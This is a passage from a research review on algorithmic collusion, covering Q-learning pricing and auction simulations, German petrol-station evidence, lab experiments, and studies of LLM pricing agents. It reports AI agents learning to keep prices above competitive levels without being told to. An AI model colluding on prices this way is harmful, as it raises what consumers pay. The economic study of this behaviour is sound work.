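A firm that slightly undercuts in a boom can double its profit and gain 12.5. If low prices follow forever, it loses an average of (4.5 + 12.5)/2 = 8.5 in each later period. Undercutting does not pay if

8.5·δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 12.5,

which requires δ to be at least 0.595. Less patient firms have to lower the boom price to make undercutting less tempting. By the same calculation, they can sustain a boom price of 3 only if δ is at least 0.583. For discount factors between 0.5 and 0.583, the best collusive price is therefore lower in booms than in downturns. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner had derived this pattern in 1986.

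Ye's Q-learners reproduced both patterns. Prices were lower in booms in more than half of the runs when the discount factor, δ, was between about 0.57 and 0.70. They were higher in booms in more than half of the runs when δ was above 0.90, and in nearly all runs when it was 0.99. When δ was close to 0.5, most programs charged the competitive price regardless of demand.

Prices switched from being lower in booms to being higher in booms at a much higher δ than predicted. At δ = 0.66, firms could have sustained the monopoly price in both states, but 60 percent of runs ended with lower prices in booms. In those runs, the average price was 1.44 in downturns and 0.77 in booms, and profits were a third of the collusive maximum. At δ = 0.96, 79 percent of runs had higher prices in booms, averaging 2.14 in downturns and 3.13 in booms, and firms earned 72 percent of the maximum.

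Ye then removed parts of the programs' memory. At δ = 0.66, almost every pair without a record of past prices settled on the competitive price in both states, as the theory predicts, because such programs cannot punish. But at δ = 0.96, the share of runs with higher prices in booms stayed at 79 percent when past prices were removed. Programs can therefore learn to raise prices in booms without a threat of retaliation, although this share alone does not show how far above the competitive level their prices were.

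Even with full memory at δ = 0.96, the best one-period price cut was unprofitable in only about half of the cases. Ye considers this enough to sustain high profits, but deterrence was much weaker than in the original logit experiment, where more than 95 percent of such cuts were unprofitable.

The programs also depended on information that should not matter. Demand in one period does not help predict demand in the next, and a firm can spot a deviation by comparing the two firms' last prices. At δ = 0.96, removing the previous period's demand from memory reduced the share of runs with higher prices in booms from 79 to 45 percent. More than a quarter of pairs then charged the same price in booms and downturns. The programs may have been less able to distinguish an ordinary response to demand from a price cut.

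### Auction rules

Two bidders in an auction resemble two sellers. Low bids leave the winner with a large profit, as high prices do for a seller, but a bidder can take the item by bidding slightly more than its rival. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the other bid in a second-price auction. If both bidders value the item equally and know this, competitive bidding drives the price close to that value in both formats.

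Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz found in 2022 that Q-learners bid collusively low in first-price auctions but not in second-price auctions. The payment rules may explain why memoryless programs would behave this way. Suppose the item is worth 1 to both bidders, bids rise in steps of 0.1, and one program bids 0.7 while the other bids 0.2. In a first-price auction, the higher bidder earns 0.3 but would earn 0.7 by bidding 0.3. Because lowering its bid to just above its rival's is more profitable, the programs can return to low bids after one experiments with a higher bid.

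In a second-price auction, the higher bidder earns 0.8 whether it bids 0.3 or 0.7, so it has no incentive to bid lower. If it bids 0.7, the other program earns nothing and can win outright only by bidding more. Bids tend to rise and do not return to a shared low level. As *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* points out, bidders in repeated auctions also naturally bid at the same time, which memoryless programs need to stay coordinated.

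Programs can also act as dealers in financial markets, quoting the prices at which they will trade. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo study dealers that use Q-learning without memory, so retaliation could not explain a lasting mark-up above the competitive price.

### Two ways to collude in simulated trading

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) comes closest to showing when each explanation applies. In its simulated market, traders buy and sell a new asset each period. Speculators know what the asset will be worth and profit by buying when it is underpriced and selling when it is overpriced. If they trade large amounts, the price moves towards the true value and their profit per unit shrinks. They would earn more in total if they all traded cautiously, but each could gain for one period by trading more.

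Two other groups determine how much a speculator can learn from the price. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Information-insensitive investors ignore news about the asset and buy more when its price is below its usual value. A market maker sets the price, trying to avoid both a large inventory and a price far from the true value. When there are many information-insensitive investors, the market maker focuses mainly on inventory, and the price responds clearly to the speculators' orders unless noise trading obscures their effect. When there are few, the market maker infers the asset's value from all orders. Speculators then trade cautiously to hide what they know, so the price mainly reflects noise.

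Two Q-learners with δ = 0.95 played the speculators. They observed the asset's current value and its value and price in the previous period. With little noise and many information-insensitive investors, the programs' profits were about 75 percent of the way from the Nash level to the cartel level. The researchers then forced one program to trade more aggressively for one period. Both programs traded aggressively in the next period, which lowered both their profits, and then gradually returned to cautious trading. An unexpected price move caused by noise traders had the same effect, but only if it was large enough. A price-trigger strategy works this way when firms cannot see each other's actions.

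When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' memory, the profit gain fell to zero. As in the pricing experiments, this also made the table smaller and easier to learn. But the programs explored so much that they visited an average entry of the larger table about 430 times through random choices, so better learning is less likely to account for the whole difference. Adding more past information raised profits. This supports the theory's claim that more memory can help firms collude.

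With a lot of noise or few information-insensitive investors, the programs still earned more than the Nash profit, but they no longer punished deviations. When a program was forced to trade more, it earned more that period and its rival did not react. The program could have repeated the profitable trade without consequences but had not learned to.

Dou and colleagues attribute this to a learning bias in which mistakes caused by losses last longer than mistakes caused by gains. For example, suppose a cautious trade always earns 1, while an aggressive one earns either 4.1 or −1.9 with equal probability, 1.1 on average. A program with a learning rate of 0.1 starts with correct values for both, so it chooses the aggressive trade. One loss lowers its value for that trade from 1.1 to 0.8, so the program switches to the cautious trade and stops learning about the aggressive one. A gain would have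 raised the value to 1.4, but the program would have kept trading aggressively, and later losses would have corrected the overestimate.

This bias is a form of incomplete learning, and it also explains why the mistake favours collusion. The competitive action is the riskier one in this market, and more noise makes it even riskier. In a market where sales vary randomly by the same amount at every price, the bias might instead lead programs to abandon high prices, because profit varies more when the margin is larger.

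The theory and the simulations agree on the conditions for each mechanism and on how it responds to changes:

| | Price triggers | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Noise trading | Low | High, or any level if there are few information-insensitive investors |
| Information-insensitive investors | Many | Few, or many with high noise |
| Response to aggressive trading | Both trade aggressively for a while | None |
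| Effect of more speculators | Less collusion | Less collusion |
| Effect of more noise | Less collusion | More collusion |
| Effect of more patience | More collusion | Little effect |

When many information-insensitive investors were present, the profit gain first fell and then rose as noise increased. In nearly all runs, the algorithms used price triggers when noise was low and showed the learning bias when noise was high. The same algorithm therefore earned high profits for different reasons at low and high noise.

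The effects of patience and noise distinguish the two mechanisms better than does the number of traders, which affects both in the same direction. But they do not show that the price-trigger strategies are full equilibria. Dou and colleagues call these strategies approximately stable because no small deviation was profitable in their tests, but a longer or larger one might have been.

### How the predictions fared

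| Verdict | Prediction | Evidence from the algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Borne out | Patience helps firms collude | Profits rise with δ in the logit market and where traders use price triggers, but gradually, without a jump at the critical value |
| Borne out | More firms make collusion harder | Profit gains fall in both pricing and trading |
| Borne out | Late or inaccurate information weakens punishment | Retaliation largely disappears when programs with independent timing see only average prices, and when noise dominates asset prices |
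| Borne out in part | Impatient firms lower prices in booms | Programs learn this pattern, but keep to it at discount factors where the theory allows higher boom prices |
| Contradicted | Firms without memory compete | Memoryless programs can keep prices high if they change them together, and bids low in first-price auctions |
| Contradicted | Without effective punishment, profits return to the Nash level | Traders in noisy markets earn more than the Nash profit without punishing |
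| Undecided | Patience raises prices because it makes punishment more costly | In the logit market, slower learning could produce the same rise |
| Undecided | More firms reduce collusion because undercutting becomes more tempting | Larger tables also make learning harder, and more exploration recovers about half of the loss with three firms |
| Undecided | A longer memory does not reduce collusion | More past information raises trading profits, but in pricing markets it also greatly enlarges the table |

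## Do the explanations hold outside simple simulations?

In the simulations, researchers choose the demand formula and the algorithm, and they can inspect the trained program afterwards. In a real market they usually see only prices and often don't know which firms use algorithms. The algorithms also vary. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) cites a survey of the repricing tools available to online sellers. About 27 percent of the tools are claimed to learn by themselves, while 44 percent of the providers use simpler methods such as fixed rules.

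### German petrol stations

The main field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to a public database and pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how the software affected margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices.

No public record shows which stations installed the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), who took part in the study, describe the method in a summary with the same title. It tracks four markers for each station:

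- how many times a day it changes its price
- how quickly it responds to rivals' price changes
- how its price responds to changes in the price of crude oil
- how its price responds to local weather.

For each marker, the researchers looked for the week with the strongest statistical evidence of a lasting change. They counted a station as an adopter if these weeks fell within four weeks of each other for at least two markers. About 20 percent of stations met this test, and most of the changes occurred in the summer of 2017.

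Simply comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading, because a well-run station might both install the software and earn higher margins for other reasons. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as an instrument, a variable that affects whether a station adopts but should not otherwise affect its margin. A brand that supports the software makes it cheaper for all its stations to install, whatever their local circumstances.

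On this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15 percent on average. The effect depended on competition:

| Local market | Effect of adoption on margins |
|---|---|
| One station | No increase |
| Two or three stations, some of which adopt | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all of which adopt | Almost 40 percent above markets without adopters |

The last figure is from Clark and Ershov. The announcement of Ershov's webinar for MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, puts it at 30 percent.

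There was no increase at stations without local rivals, which suggests that the software works by changing how stations compete. If it only predicted demand better, these stations should benefit too.

In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins began to rise only about a year after all stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms. In two-station markets where both had adopted them, each station became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The researchers interpret the delay and the faster responses as signs that the algorithms learned to collude.

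The faster responses are weaker evidence than they seem, because speed of response is one of the markers used to identify adopters. But that overlap does not explain why stations responded faster only to price cuts. It is also uncertain which stations were adopters. The 2021 draft used three markers instead of four and classified about 30 percent of stations as adopters.

### Why margins do not reveal the mechanism

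Suppose two gas stations charge the same price, one cuts its price by two cents, and the other matches the cut within minutes. The price record would look the same under three different explanations. The second station's program may have learned to match cuts as a punishment because doing so deters them. It may be following a fixed rule that the owner set and never changed. Or it may match cuts for no strategic reason, while both programs wrongly estimate that larger or longer cuts would lose money.

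To distinguish them, researchers would need to know how much a price cut earned and how much other cuts would have earned. The German database records prices but not sales, so researchers cannot measure these earnings directly from it.

The year's delay also fits more than one explanation. Under the punishment view, it could arise because Q-learners need a long time to learn to retaliate. Under the commitment view, managers could need a year to notice that rivals now match their prices and that a higher price has become safe. Learning errors could also take that long to push prices up. The developers say their programs train on past data before setting prices, so the simulations' exploration schedules may not apply to them at all.

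Margins at German stations did not rise when only some stations adopted pricing algorithms. This counts against the simplest version of the commitment view, because in Brown and MacKay's model prices rise when a single firm reacts faster than its rival. Margins could still depend on commitment if all firms have to commit, as in Lamba and Zhuk's model.

Shared software, which is outside the five explanations, may also have helped cause the increase. Many German stations used software from the same developer, a2i Systems (Harrington 2024). If competing stations share a program, it could pool their information and coordinate their prices directly. Clark and Ershov therefore recommend that competition authorities find out which stations use which software.

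### People and programs in the same market

A laboratory experiment can show whether programs charge more than the people they replace. Werner had people and Q-learners compete in the same simple market. Two or three firms with no costs each choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest firm if its price is at most 4, and firms tied for the lowest price share the customers. The monopoly price is 4 and the competitive benchmark is 1. With two firms, 2 is also a Nash price, because a firm earns 60 whether it shares the market at 2 or takes all of it at 1.

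The programs trained against each other first. Werner then selected one for the mixed markets that was profitable and hard to exploit, and switched off its learning. Participants played three games, each of which had a 95 percent chance of continuing after every round. The average prices were:

| Sellers | Two-firm market | Three-firm market |
|---|---|---|
| Only people | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One program, the rest people | 2.61 | 1.32 |
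| Two programs and one person | – | 2.48 |
| Only programs | 3.97 | 2.26 |

With two firms, replacing one person with a program had no statistically significant effect on the price, but replacing both raised it almost to the monopoly level. This resembles the German finding that margins rise only when all stations adopt pricing algorithms. With three firms, people's average price rose with experience, from 1.57 in the first game to 2.40 in the third, which was statistically indistinguishable from the programs' average.

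The comparison favours the programs because they had far more practice than the participants, who played 53 rounds. With the settings Werner used for two firms, the programs' exploration rate takes about 460 million periods to fall to 1 percent.

The selected program followed a version of win-stay, lose-shift. It charged 4 if all firms had charged 4 or all had charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise charged 1. With two firms, a rival that undercuts at 3 earns 180 and then 30 in the punishment round, instead of 120 in each round from charging 4. Undercutting therefore doesn't increase its profit if δ is at least 2/3, which supports the punishment view for this market. In the two-firm simulations with the same settings, 81 percent of runs produced strategies that made deviations unprofitable.

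The same rule cannot deter undercutting with three firms. A person who faces two such programs earns 80 per round by always charging 4, but can average 100 by alternating between 3 and 1, which earn 180 and 20 in turn. Three programs that all followed this rule would not be in equilibrium, since each could gain by alternating. Werner estimates that 29 percent of participants alternated like this against two programs, and that the same share did so against one program, although alternating then averages 105 and always charging 4 earns 120.

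Prices were lowest in markets with two people and one program because the program would charge 4 only after all three firms had charged the same price, and the people rarely coordinated on one.

### Whether people hand over their pricing

Firms also have to decide whether to use an algorithm. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, offered some participants the program from Werner's two-firm market. One group of 100 set prices without help, another could hand over all pricing to the program for a whole game, and a third could ask it for recommendations and override them in any round. Each person played five games. The researchers told the two groups with access to the program how well it had performed in Werner's experiment.

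On average, about 53 percent used the program when the choice was binding and 82 percent when they could override it. Both rates fell as participants gained experience. The average prices were:

| | First game | Fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| No program available | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Binding delegation | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Recommendations | 2.09 | 2.22 |

By the fifth game, access to a collusive program lowered prices. The price was always 4 when both participants delegated fully, but after the first game both did so in only about a quarter of markets in the delegation group. In the recommendation group, both participants usually asked for advice but often overrode it. They tended to follow advice to charge a low price after a deviation, but did not reliably follow advice to return to the high price.

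This partly supports the commitment view, because the same program produced higher prices when people could not override it. But it also shows that people may not choose to commit even when doing so would benefit both of them. In Lamba and Zhuk's model, firms choose between pricing rules and end up at the monopoly price, whereas these participants could choose only between one rule and their own judgement, and many preferred their judgement.

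The program's learning was switched off in both experiments, so they cannot show whether learning errors would persist against people, who might undercut more often or more cleverly than another program does.

### Language models as sellers

Large language models are trained on vast amounts of text and then trained further to respond to written instructions, so a firm can ask one to set prices without first training it in that market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested pricing agents based on these models in the two-firm logit market of Calvano and colleagues. They also cite reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and the Chinese resale platform Xianyu have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

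Each firm used a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4. In every period, the model received its unit cost, an upper limit on sensible prices, and up to 100 periods of both firms' prices and its own sales and profits. It also received the plans and insights it had written in the previous period, which served as its memory. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention collusion or reveal the demand formula. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

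Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of 300 periods each. One version repeated that the agent should not do anything that undermined profitability. The other encouraged it to try risky or aggressive strategies and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the Nash level with both versions. They were higher with the first version, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

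Agents with the first version consistently said yes when the researchers asked whether a product usually sells more at a lower price, so missing information about demand did not cause the difference. By contrast, the programs of Asker and colleagues cut their prices sharply once they had this kind of information. Fish and colleagues report similar results with the newer GPT-5.2 at a high level of reasoning.

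To find out why the agents avoided low prices, Fish and colleagues searched their plans for mentions of price wars. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned price wars, but 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. The researchers then restarted the simulations at early periods and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Such a plan can therefore raise prices, but because the sentences were rare, the experiment does not show how much of the original increase they caused.

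The agents also tended to lower their prices after a rival's cut and raise them after a rival's increase, and the response faded over several periods. This is consistent with rewards and punishments. But a firm that charges its best reply in each round would also move its price in the same direction as its rival's, so the pattern alone does not show that undercutting was unprofitable.

### Markets that mix language models

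Real competitors may use models from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in the logit market and gave them inexpensive versions of four models: Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek, from the Chinese company of the same name. With four sellers, the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods. Some of the results were:

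| Sellers | Average profit gain | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

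The GPT sellers earned low profits because their prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, not because they competed. In markets with two GPT sellers and two sellers using another model, prices settled in only 6 of 60 runs.

Mixing models did not reduce profits in general. Profits depended on where prices started and when the sellers stopped adjusting them. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, before either had seen any market data. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models rarely changed them. Markets that included Gemini therefore tended to settle at higher prices, although the evidence for most individual combinations is weak once Lee corrects for the number of comparisons. In these markets, Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek but more than GPT. When paired with DeepSeek, it charged 1.85 on average, while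 DeepSeek charged 1.79 and earned more.

Retaliation explains little of this. After period 30, Gemini lowered its price in only 22 percent of the cases where a rival had newly undercut it, and Claude in 18 percent. A seller that cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the other three stay at 2.05 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34, so when retaliation is this weak, a seller could gain a lot by undercutting.

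In four of the 20 runs with only Gemini, all sellers kept their prices at 3.00, where each earns about 0.034, less than half the Nash profit. A seller that cut its price to 1.80 on its own would have earned about 0.54, sixteen times what it earned at 3.00. The sellers nevertheless wrote in their notes that the situation was a stable equilibrium that no firm had reason to leave.

Explanations based on random exploration do not apply directly to language models, which have no table of outdated Q-values and no exploration schedule that runs out. Language models also start with knowledge of pricing and strategy, and they settle within dozens of periods, whereas Q-learners take hundreds of thousands. But a language model that stops trying other prices after 30 periods may miss a large profit because, like a locked-in Q-learner, it has not learned that undercutting is profitable.

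Lee's results may not extend to stronger models, because the experiment used each company's cheapest model and kept reasoning to a minimum. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also suggests that the mix of models matters. In its experiments, differences between agents usually weaken collusion, but pairing a larger model with a smaller one can strengthen it, because the larger one sets a high price and the smaller one follows.

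Instructions can also change these agents' prices directly, which is impossible with a Q-learner. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, telling the agents to avoid collusion pushed prices below the Nash level, almost down to cost. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* reproduced the effect of Fish and colleagues' two sets of instructions with DeepSeek-V3.1. In that study, a written warning lowered prices but left them above the Nash level, so the effect of a warning seems to depend on its wording, the model or both. Charging the agents for the expected damages from collusion brought prices close to the Nash level, and adding a competitor that entered at random lowered them further.

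### What would distinguish the explanations in a real market

Prices alone are not enough to test the explanations, but records of sales, costs and software settings would allow much better tests. Unplanned events could also help. For example, if a technical fault stopped a firm from seeing its rivals' prices, the firm could not retaliate until the fault was fixed.

| Explanation | Would count for it | Would count against it |
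|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Price cuts of various sizes and lengths lose money overall because rivals respond, and firms start to undercut when rivals cannot see their prices | A firm can keep undercutting at a profit, or prices stay high after firms learn that rivals can no longer respond |
| Incomplete learning | A firm that tests low prices for longer finds that they pay, and then keeps them | Thorough tests show that no lower price would raise long-run profit |
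| Linked errors | Firms that change prices together underestimate how sensitive customers are, and prices fall when the firms experiment at different times | Prices stay high although each firm tests prices independently and estimates demand correctly |
| Selection among equilibria | No firm can gain by changing its strategy, and similar markets settle at different prices depending on how their software learns or what it records | Firms stay at high prices although another strategy would clearly earn more |
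| Commitment | Prices rise when firms install rules they cannot easily change, and fall when they can revise them at any time | Prices are just as high when firms can revise their rules at any time |

More than one explanation could hold in the same market. A fixed pricing rule may also punish price cuts, so evidence of punishment would not rule out commitment as an explanation. To distinguish the two, an investigator would have to vary how easily firms can change their rules separately from how those rules respond to rivals.

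Language models make some of these tests easier. If a firm keeps its instructions, price history and the agent's notes, an investigator can restart the agent from any past period, as Fish and colleagues did. The investigator can then force a price cut or change a single sentence. Rerunning one firm's agent would show how it responds, but measuring whether the price cut is profitable also requires the rivals' agents and a reliable estimate of demand.
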